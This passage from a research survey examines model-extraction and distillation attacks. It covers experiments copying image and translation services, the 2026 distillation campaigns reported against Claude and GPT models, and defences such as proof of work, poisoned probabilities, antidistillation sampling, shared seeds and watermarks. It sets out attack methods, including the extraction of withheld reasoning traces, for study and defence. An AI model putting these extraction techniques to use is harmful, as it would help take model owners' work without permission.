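When the team increased the number of queries for four of the attacks from 100 to 10,000, the copies' average accuracy stayed flat for SeqKD and rose slightly for SODA. It fell for QEDKS and for Model Leeching, whose steepest drop came between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. At 10,000 queries, the SeqKD and SODA copies also resembled the victim less and produced more repetitive text, while the QEDKS copies stayed as similar to the victim as before.

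Unsuitable training settings may explain part of these declines, because each attack used the same training procedure at every query budget. The queries were also a broad mixture of conversation, mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, and similar data had barely improved the ChatGPT copies. The declines therefore do not show that copies of language models stop improving after 1,000 queries.

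The starting model also makes the flat curves hard to interpret. The victim's developer made this model and had already tuned it to follow instructions, so it may have had little left to learn from answers to ordinary questions. The comparison of the six attacks does not include this model before copying, and the budget curves begin at 100 queries instead of zero. A flat curve could mean that the copy learned all it was going to learn from the first 100 answers, or that it never learned anything from the victim that affected its accuracy.

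## Commercial services and reported distillation campaigns

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers trained or downloaded the victim, so they had its test set and knew its accuracy. People who test a commercial service lack both. They can score the service and the copy on a public benchmark, or gather their own inputs and count how often the two agree. The result depends on how closely the test inputs resemble the ones that paying customers send.

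### Image services

Orekondy and colleagues copied a commercial service that reports attributes of faces. Their copies reached 0.76 to 0.82 of the service's performance for about $30 of queries, or 15,000 to 30,000 images at $1 to $2 per thousand. When the team queried its own victim models with unrelated photographs, the copies reached 0.81 to 0.96, but with 60,000 queries, so the commercial service was not obviously harder to copy. The ratio may overstate how good the copies are, as it did for Diabetic5, if each attribute has only a few possible values and a guess is often right.

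Later tests used far fewer queries. In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues copied four services. Microsoft's Azure platform trained two of the models on labelled images of traffic signs and flowers that the team uploaded. The company Clarifai had trained the other two on its own private data. One Clarifai model sorts images into five categories for content moderation, and the other judges whether an image is safe to view at work.

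Before making any queries, the team trained the copy on unlabelled images with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to recognise when two altered images come from the same picture. The team then queried the target model with the images the copy was most uncertain about. The table compares these copies with the team's baseline, which skipped the SimCLR training.

| Service | Classes | Queries | Cost | Fidelity, baseline | Fidelity, with SimCLR |
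|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe for work | 2 | 360 | $0.43 | 48.5% | 84.1% |
| Safe for work | 2 | 1,080 | $1.30 | 50.3% | 91.5% |
| Moderation | 5 | 240 | $0.29 | 73.5% | 83.4% |
| Moderation | 5 | 960 | $1.15 | 79.7% | 85.1% |
| Flowers | 17 | 500 | $1.00 | 17.3% | 33.5% |
| Flowers | 17 | 1,500 | $3.00 | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 1,000 | $2.00 | 27.9% | 24.1% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 4,000 | $8.00 | 41.8% | 46.6% |

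In a separate comparison, the safe-for-work copy reached 95.1% fidelity with 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16. This headline result comes from the easiest of the paper's four tasks. The flower and traffic-sign copies agreed with their victims on only about half the test images, but both were still improving quickly. The safe-for-work copy, by contrast, gained less than two points from four times as many queries. Atli's team had copied a traffic-sign classifier to 94.8% accuracy with 100,000 queries, which would cost $200 at Azure's price.

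The safe-for-work result also has two weaknesses. After 1,080 queries, the baseline copy agreed with the service no more than half the time. A network should learn something about such a coarse distinction from a thousand labelled pictures, so the baseline was probably poor. The team had also collected its query images by category, 2,500 of each, so it had a good idea of the service's answers before sending any queries. A network trained on those categories without any queries might have agreed with the service nearly as often, but the comparison does not include one.

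### Translation services

In the most convincing test on live services, Wallace, Stern and Song (*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, 2020) copied the English-to-German systems of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences from WMT14, a public dataset, and trained a new network on the German translations, which the services returned without probabilities.

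The team scored the services and the copies by BLEU, a number from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. They tested on news articles, which resembled the queries, and on transcripts of TED talks, which did not.

| Service | News, service | News, copy | TED talks, service | TED talks, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
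| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

A public benchmark would be misleading if the services had trained on it, because they would score higher on it than on customers' text. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by comparing each service's scores on the training and test portions of WMT14. The scores were about equal, which suggests that the services had trained on neither.

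They also measured fidelity by computing BLEU between each copy's translations and its victim's, which gave 65.6 for Google, 67.7 for Bing and 69.0 for Systran. In a local experiment, two networks that differed only in their random seeds scored 62.1 against each other. That experiment used another language pair, so the comparison is rough, but the copies seem to have picked up some of each service's particular wording as well as how to translate.

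The English-German results lack a baseline trained without the victim's outputs. WMT14 includes human translations, so an adversary could have trained on those for free. The team's Nepali-to-English test better indicates how much querying a service can help, because Nepali has few human translations to learn from. Google scored 22.1 BLEU, the best public system scored 15.1, and a copy trained on Google's translations of about two million Nepali sentences scored 22.0. Querying the service closed nearly the whole gap, although the public system probably differed from the copy in other ways too.

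The team trained one copy of each service, using a single dataset size, so these results don't show how many sentences were necessary. Their local experiments give limited evidence on this. A copy queried with the victim's own training sentences, which came from TED talks, scored 34.4 BLEU, compared with the victim's 34.6. Another copy, queried with three times as many sentences from parliamentary debates, scored 33.9, so copies can still learn from unrelated sentences, though more slowly. With the TED sentences, the copy learned faster than the victim had learned from human translations, perhaps because machine translations are simpler and more regular.

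### What the queries cost

List prices for image services have stayed in a narrow range. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) gives $1.30 per thousand queries for Amazon and $1.50 for Google. Four years later, Zhao and colleagues listed prices from $0.30 to $1.50 for image and text services. Custom models on Azure cost them $2.

The 4.5 million sentences contained 641 million characters, which would have cost $12,803 to translate at Google's price of $20 per million characters. Bing sold a $6,000 subscription that covered up to a billion characters. The team estimated that an adversary who avoided the paid interfaces could have collected the same translations for about $10 of computer time, far less than either list price.

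Tramèr and colleagues proposed judging a copy by the fees it saves. By that measure, copying Google's translator at list price saves money only for someone who needs more than 641 million characters translated, and training the copy adds to the cost. This would be a poor deal for most customers but an excellent one for a company that wants to sell translations.

*Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) argues that researchers have exaggerated how cost-effective extraction is, because many attacks include expensive steps that contribute little. It proposes a cheaper attack and concludes that extraction remains a substantial threat. The criticism applies much more to data-free attacks, which use millions of queries, than to the tests on live services, where an adversary with suitable images spent a few dollars.

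### The campaigns reported in 2026

In 2026, AI companies and the US government published accusations of distillation involving far more queries than any of these experiments used. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the first detailed count on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company attributed more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The exchanges went through about 24,000 accounts that Anthropic considers fraudulent.

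Anthropic attributed the three campaigns "with high confidence" using network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It said all three targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and use of software tools. The accounts generally reached Claude through resellers, because Anthropic does not sell access in China.

On 10 June, Anthropic described a larger campaign in a letter to two US senators. The company counted over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Anthropic attributed the exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

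Google has reported that a single campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

OpenAI reported a campaign that involved fewer queries but sought more sensitive answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to obtain the reasoning that its models produce before answering, which OpenAI withholds from users. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the activity. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot but was unsure whether all the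 activity was connected. It published no technical evidence for the link and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

| Accuser | Attributed to | Exchanges | Accounts | Mean per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | – |
| | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | "Hundreds" | Thousands |
| | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | – |
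| | All three | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Anthropic, June | Operators linked to Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| OpenAI, 24–25 July only | Partly Moonshot | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

### What the averages hide

The mean of 670 exchanges per account does not describe any of the three campaigns in Anthropic's February count well. If Moonshot's "hundreds" of accounts means between 200 and 900, each account made between 3,800 and 17,000 exchanges on average, and accounts in the other two campaigns averaged about 560. Anthropic also found that one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so an account's total traffic may have been much larger than the part that belonged to the campaign.

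To estimate how large a query budget an adversary could reach, a model's owner needs the whole distribution of exchanges per account, because very different distributions can have the same mean. Suppose 24,000 accounts make 667 exchanges each, for a total of 16 million. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would not block any of them. If instead 1,000 of the accounts make 15,000 exchanges each and the other 23,000 make about 43 each, the total is still about 16 million, but the same limit would cut it to about 2 million.

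The Alibaba-linked campaign ran for 45 days, so each account averaged only 26 exchanges per day, which a programmer working with an AI assistant could easily exceed. This average assumes that every account was active throughout, but Anthropic says that new accounts replaced banned ones. Anthropic's February report gives no dates for the three campaigns, so nobody can calculate a daily rate for them.

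These counts cover only what the providers detected and attributed. The true totals would be higher if some distillation traffic went undetected, and lower if the providers misclassified ordinary customers' requests as distillation. No outside group has published a count to check the providers' figures against.

### A budget without a curve

The three company reports give query counts but not the accuracy of any copy, so they can't show how accuracy grows with the number of queries. Anthropic was unusually well placed to say more about MiniMax, because it detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic said this let it see the whole process from data collection to launch, but it published no test of how much the finished model had gained.

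Even the number of queries to plot on an accuracy curve is uncertain, because an exchange is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic says that some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. This produces scores for reinforcement learning, and the copy never trains on Claude's text. Other prompts may have generated practice tasks. In agentic work, where a model carries out a task in many steps, one task can take dozens of exchanges.

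A training set can also contain more examples than the number of answers taken from the original model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of them, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used a second OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers have described refining and scoring GPT-4 answers before training smaller Qwen models on them.

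Tokens would be a better measure than exchanges, but no provider has published a token count for a campaign. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, Anthropic's February total is about 16 billion tokens and the Alibaba-linked one about 29 billion. The first is over a hundred times the largest dataset of ChatGPT answers that Gudibande's team used. Both are within the range where *Distillation Scaling Laws* found that more teacher output still lowered a student's loss. Campaigns of that size are large enough to matter for broad copying if the developers trained on most of the text. At a list price of $1 per million tokens, 16 billion tokens would cost $16,000, and the cost rises in proportion to the price.

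The smaller campaigns could also have collected enough data to improve a model. OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts in two days, nearly as many as the 17,000 reasoning traces used to train Bespoke-32B, which scored more than twice as high as its base model in a mathematics contest. But OpenAI has not published how many of the prompts extracted reasoning, or whether anyone trained a model on the results.

The campaigns also had more than one victim model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which is good evidence that MiniMax valued access to the strongest available answers. Because its queries were split between two Claude models, MiniMax's scores would not form an extraction curve for either one, even if it published them for every stage of training.

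### The US advisory

The US government made the broadest accusation on 8 September 2026, in the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies that Anthropic had named. They write that the six extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from late 2024 onwards, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. A White House memo had alleged in April that such campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", ASIS International reported.

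The advisory identifies which models were trained on data from which victims. It states, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on "significant" amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, and Kimi-K2 on data from GPT-4o. The agencies do not quantify "significant" or estimate how well either model would have done without the data.

According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but the dates as printed cannot be right. These errors make the advisory a weak basis for deciding which model was distilled from which, though they do not refute the general accusation, for which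 the agencies may hold unpublished evidence.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 Claude exchanges to DeepSeek. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, at $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $1,500. DeepSeek may have queried other services far more heavily, but the agencies are unlikely to mean the price of queries. Their objection makes more sense if they mean what DeepSeek would have had to spend to develop the same abilities without the American models.

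### How much distillation explains

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and distillation is a neutral and widely used technique. Reuters reports that Chinese officials had made a similar defence in private at talks in Chengdu in July, calling distillation a standard way of developing AI. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

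The defence is correct about the technique, which American laboratories use on their own models, but it does not address the complaint about access. Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competing ones, and Anthropic's complaint also concerns fraudulent accounts and regional restrictions. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models. This is a different kind of borrowing, because the Chinese developers chose to publish those models for download.

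Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The advisory calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and Anthropic says their advances depend "in significant part" on American models. All of these sources have an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for example, competes with the companies it accuses and supports the chip export controls that it says distillation undermines.

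The published counts cannot establish whether more queries produce a better model. In Anthropic's February count, MiniMax made over 80 times as many Claude exchanges as DeepSeek, yet it was DeepSeek's model that had alarmed American rivals a year earlier. This weighs against any simple link between detected queries and model quality. But the count covers only one provider, and OpenAI has separately accused DeepSeek of copying its models.

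Measuring how much the accused companies gained from distillation would require two versions of the same model, one trained with the American models' answers and one without. Only those companies have the data and models to do this. The nearest published test is DeepSeek's own comparison of training a smaller model on R1's traces with training it by reinforcement learning. Training on the traces worked much better, which shows that distillation could account for much of a smaller model's ability. The test does not show how much a leading laboratory gains when its own model is already nearly as strong as the victim model.

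## Experiments on defences

A model's owner can defend against extraction by limiting queries, altering the model's answers or watermarking them. Usage limits, detection and higher prices reduce the number of queries an adversary can make, so the adversary stops earlier on the same extraction curve. Altered answers change the curve, because the copy learns less from each query. Watermarks don't change the curve, but they help the owner prove afterwards that someone trained on the model's output. Most of these defences also disadvantage honest users, so a useful test reports the effect on them as well as on the copy's accuracy.

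### Fewer or more expensive queries

PRADA, a 2019 monitoring method that Diao and colleagues describe, tracks the distribution of a user's consecutive queries and raises an alarm when that distribution departs from ordinary behaviour. The model's owner must then decide whether to block the account, which would cut off a paying customer if the alarm was false.

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes a graded response in which the service runs the model as usual but makes the user's computer solve a puzzle before it can read the answer. Typically, the computer has to find a number that a scrambling function, called a hash, turns into an output starting with a set number of binary zeros. It can only try one number after another, so each extra zero doubles the expected work, while the service can check a solution in one step.

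The difficulty of each puzzle depends on how much information the account has already extracted. The service estimates this with PATE, a method from privacy research. The owner splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each part and has the models vote on every query. If nearly all of them agree, no single part of the data had much influence on the answer, so it reveals less than an answer that splits the vote. The service adds up these estimates for each account and gives harder puzzles to accounts with high totals. In the paper's tests, the estimate reliably identified users who were trying to extract more information than expected.

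If an ordinary puzzle takes a tenth of a second, an adversary would need 75 minutes of computing to get 45,000 answers. Seven more zeros would make each puzzle take 128 times as long, and the same answers would need 160 hours. The model's accuracy is unaffected because the answers don't change. Honest users also have to spend computing time, and those with unusual inputs would probably spend the most, since such inputs are also likely to split the vote.

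### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

The largest reported cuts in harvested data come from the companies that run commercial language models. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave "early evidence" that new safeguards had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, the company counted reasoning tokens and put the number extracted at "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

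*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 for a Chinese financial news site, describes several safeguards that Anthropic combines. Anthropic restricts access to its models' reasoning and uses a classifier to block attempts to extract it. It tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for the blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

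Defences also affect honest users. The classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, but it could still wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million honest requests, and users pay for those too. An Anthropic help page says that developers with new accounts can no longer edit the messages, tools or instructions around a record of Claude's reasoning during a conversation. On the newest models, the restriction applies to every account. The company acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses and offers other ways to support them. Anthropic said publicly that it had also given up "meaningful" revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, 许 reports.

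Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so if its monitoring now misses a larger share than before, the true reduction is smaller than 90 to 99%.

OpenAI staff attacked the company's own models to measure how often they could extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts, as described in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). These figures are averages over internal tests, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). They are success rates for one set of attacks, so they don't show how much data a real campaign would collect.

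O'Shei objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the first sign that an autonomous agent is going wrong often appears in its reasoning. If users can see less of it, a faulty agent may run for longer before anyone stops it.

These figures don't measure how capable a copy is, but 许 reports that Anthropic did test how much a model's reasoning helps one. A model distilled from Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. A model distilled from summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. OpenAI also found that student models trained on exact reasoning did better in coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries. An adversary who lost all the full reasoning but could still collect summaries might therefore lose about nine points on this benchmark, much less than a 99% fall in data might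 suggest.

### How a smaller budget affects the copy

How much a cut in the query budget reduces the copy's accuracy depends on where the adversary was on the curve of accuracy against number of queries. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the copy's capabilities also depend on the computing power available for training.

The table uses the fitted formula to compare two hypothetical copies whose excess disagreement shrinks with an exponent of 0.44. The first has no floor, and the second has almost reached its floor of 10%.

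| Share of queries left | Disagreement, no floor | Disagreement, nearly saturated |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.0% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| 1% | 37.9% | 11.5% |

If disagreement between the copy and the original has no floor, cutting the number of queries a hundredfold multiplies it by 100^0.44, or about 7.6. On the nearly saturated curve, the same cut adds only 1.3 points. This is only an illustration, because the exponent comes from copies of SimpleNet, a small image classifier, and may be wrong for language models.

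Measured results also differ widely in how much a cut in queries harms the copy. SimpleNet's copy disagreed with its victim on 9.4% of test images after 45,000 queries and on 27.0% after 5,000, so a ninefold cut would nearly triple the disagreement. The copy in the *DeepTracer* experiment stopped improving at about 1 million queries, so an adversary who had planned to make 40 million could lose 97.5% of them and still get about the same copy.

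The closest comparison for language models is a rough one between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one trained on 17,000 reasoning traces and the other on 800,000. The first copy was trained on 98% fewer traces but scored only 9.3 points lower on the AIME mathematics contest.

A 99% cut would probably hurt an adversary with a modest budget much more than one whose campaign had already collected far more than it needed. One per cent of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February is 160,000, more than nine times the number of traces in the smaller R1 set. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the October figures count tokens instead of exchanges.

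### Poisoned probabilities and changed labels

A service can also return less informative answers, such as only the top class. The experiments with fuller answers showed that this has a large effect on some copies and almost none on others. Prediction poisoning returns the full list of probabilities but changes them to mislead the copy's training. Diao and colleagues describe a 2019 version by Orekondy's team that chooses the changes that most distort the adversary's gradients.

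The bird photograph shows how this works. In the table, each push on the copy's logits is the victim's probability minus the copy's.

| | Sparrow | Finch | Wren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy's probabilities | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Honest answer | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Push from honest answer | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Poisoned answer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Push from poisoned answer | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The poisoned answer still puts sparrow first, so a user who reads only the top class is unaffected. But training on it raises the copy's probability for wren, which the unaltered answer would have lowered. A user who relies on the probabilities, for example to decide when to ask a human expert, is also misled.

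Other defences in the same survey of earlier work are meant to spare honest users. One gives wrong answers only to queries that look different from the victim model's normal inputs. Another, QUEEN, starts to alter its answers once a user's queries pass a sensitivity threshold. Both depend on distinguishing honest users from attackers.

If the victim returns only labels, the owner can poison an answer only by changing its label. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences that changed about 1% of the labels, and in most cases the copy's performance fell by no more than 1%. This is a poor trade, since the defences would also give honest users wrong labels about 1% of the time.

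The small effect makes sense. If a defence changes 1% of 45,000 labels, the copy still trains on 44,550 unaltered ones, and the changes mostly act as noise unless they follow a pattern the copy can learn. The victims also made many more mistakes than that without any defence. SimpleNet misclassified 8.2% of test images, but its CINIC-10 copy reached 87.6% accuracy.

### Antidistillation sampling

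The owner of a language model can alter its answers more freely, because many different sentences can express the same reasoning. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) use this freedom to choose words that are acceptable to the reader but bad for a copy to train on.

The owner does not know which model the adversary will train, so the method uses a stand-in, called the proxy. It has four steps:

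1. The owner chooses a task to protect, such as mathematical reasoning, and measures the proxy's loss ℓ on it. The gradient g = ∇ℓ gives the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights θ raises this loss fastest.
2. The owner saves two versions of the proxy. One has its weights moved a small distance ε along g, which makes it slightly worse at the task, and the other has them moved the same distance the opposite way.
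3. Before the victim writes each token, both versions compute a log-probability for every possible next token. The difference gives each token y a score:

Δ(y) = [ln p(y; θ + εg) − ln p(y; θ − εg)] / 2ε

4. The victim samples its next token with probability proportional to exp(ln p_V(y)/T + λΔ(y)), where p_V is its own probability, T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence.

A high score means that the worse proxy gives the token a higher probability than the original proxy does, so training on that token should make a copy worse too. This is because training the proxy on token y moves its weights along the gradient of ln p(y), which changes its task loss at a rate given by the inner product of that gradient and g. The same inner product gives the rate at which ln p(y) changes when the weights move along g. The owner can therefore score the whole vocabulary with two runs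 of the proxy, instead of calculating a separate gradient for every token.

Suppose the victim gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, the temperature is 1, and λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the others. The new probabilities are about 0.36, 0.63 and 0.02. The second token becomes more likely than the first, but the third remains rare because the victim gave it a probability of only 0.01.

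Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter victim distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student, each of the last two with 3 billion parameters. On the exam-knowledge test MMLU, the victim scored 72%, and a student trained on its ordinary answers scored up to 52%. The team then gave up about 4% of the victim's accuracy in two different ways:

| Sampling method | Loss of victim's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
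|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Up to 52% |
| Higher temperature | About 4% | About 52% |
| Antidistillation | About 4% | As low as 40% |

The comparison with temperature matters because any method that makes the victim worse might also make its copies worse. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) likewise compares students at equal victim accuracy. In another of Savani's comparisons, the victim kept 70% accuracy, while training on its traces left the student less accurate than before distillation. With temperature alone, the victim's accuracy had to fall to 20% to have this effect on the student.

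Once a defence has made distillation useless, leaving the student worse than it started adds little protection, because an adversary who tests the student can go back to the starting model. These figures also don't show how the student's accuracy changes as the number of traces grows, so it is unclear whether the defence lowers the maximum accuracy or only increases the number of traces needed to reach it.

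*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that a test must assess whether the reasoning remains fluent and usable, as well as the victim's accuracy. The defence also adds computation. Running a 3-billion-parameter proxy twice per token takes nearly as much computation as running the 7-billion-parameter victim once, although the addition would be minor for a victim with hundreds of billions of parameters.

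Another defence is to rewrite the victim's reasoning traces. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), rewritten traces reduced a student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to about 10%, which is close to guessing. Swapping 30 individual tokens per trace had a limited effect. A different version, which changed an average of more than 100 tokens in arithmetic problems, worked better, so the amount of rewriting may matter.

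*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that some defences look effective immediately after distillation but fail later, so early measurements can overstate a defence's strength.

### Shared randomness between accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* tries to weaken the copy without changing the quality of any answer. A generative model turns a prompt and some random numbers into an output, and normally every request gets fresh random numbers. Diao and colleagues have the service choose these numbers so that answers to different accounts overlap.

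The simplest version applies to a model that takes no prompts. The service counts each account's requests and uses the count to set the random seed. An account never receives the same seed twice, so its own outputs are as varied as before, but every account gets the same first output, the same second output, and so on.

An adversary with K accounts that each make T requests would normally collect K × T independent samples, but under this scheme they collect only T different ones. With 50 accounts making 1,000 requests each, the adversary gets 1,000 different samples instead of 50,000. The defence changes how the service generates its answers, which affects the copy in the same way as a smaller query budget.

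The team prove a bound on the gap between the copy's average loss on its training data and its loss on new data. With ordinary sampling, the bound shrinks as 1/√(KT), where K is the number of accounts and T is the number of requests per account. With shared seeds, it shrinks as 1/√T, so it is √K times as large, or about seven times for 50 accounts. Adding accounts then no longer helps, and the copy improves only if each account makes more requests, which the owner can detect more easily.

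The version for models with prompts sorts requests by meaning. It sets the seed from the type of request and how many requests of that type the account has made. Two accounts that ask similar questions therefore get answers based on the same random numbers. How much this slows learning depends on how many types of request the adversary's task involves. The team designed the defence against adversaries who want one skill, and their proof for this version covers that case.

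The defence was tested on image generation, with ImageNet requests spread over 50 accounts. It was also tested on mathematics and programming, with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model as the victim and three students of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The students did worse in both settings, on measures that included image quality and task accuracy.

"Lossless" here means that, for any one account, each answer has the same probability as it would without the defence, and repeated answers remain independent. The definition does not cover comparisons between accounts. Most users would never notice the difference, but two pupils who each ask for a poem about autumn for the first time, in the same words, would get the same poem. A research group that pooled answers from its members' accounts would also get less variety than it expected.

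### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the victim's answers. One method, GINSEW, adds a secret wave-like signal to the probabilities from which the model samples its words. If a copy trained on those words shows the same signal, the owner has evidence of where the copy's training data came from. A 2024 study by Sander's team, cited by Diao and colleagues, found that traces of a text watermark remain detectable in a copy even when only a small fraction of its training data was watermarked.

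Watermarks help the owner identify a copy, but they do not make the copy less accurate or require the adversary to make more queries. They are useful only if the owner can test the suspected copy and act on the result, such as by going to court. Most also slightly change the distribution of the victim's answers, which may make the answers a little worse for honest users even if nobody copies the model.

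False alarms are the main risk for anyone who relies on a watermark as evidence. Many schemes test for unusual frequencies of particular tokens, which can also occur by chance in a model that was not trained on the victim's answers. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, testing 200 such models would flag about two. An owner who plans to accuse a competitor therefore needs a much lower rate, or other evidence such as account records.
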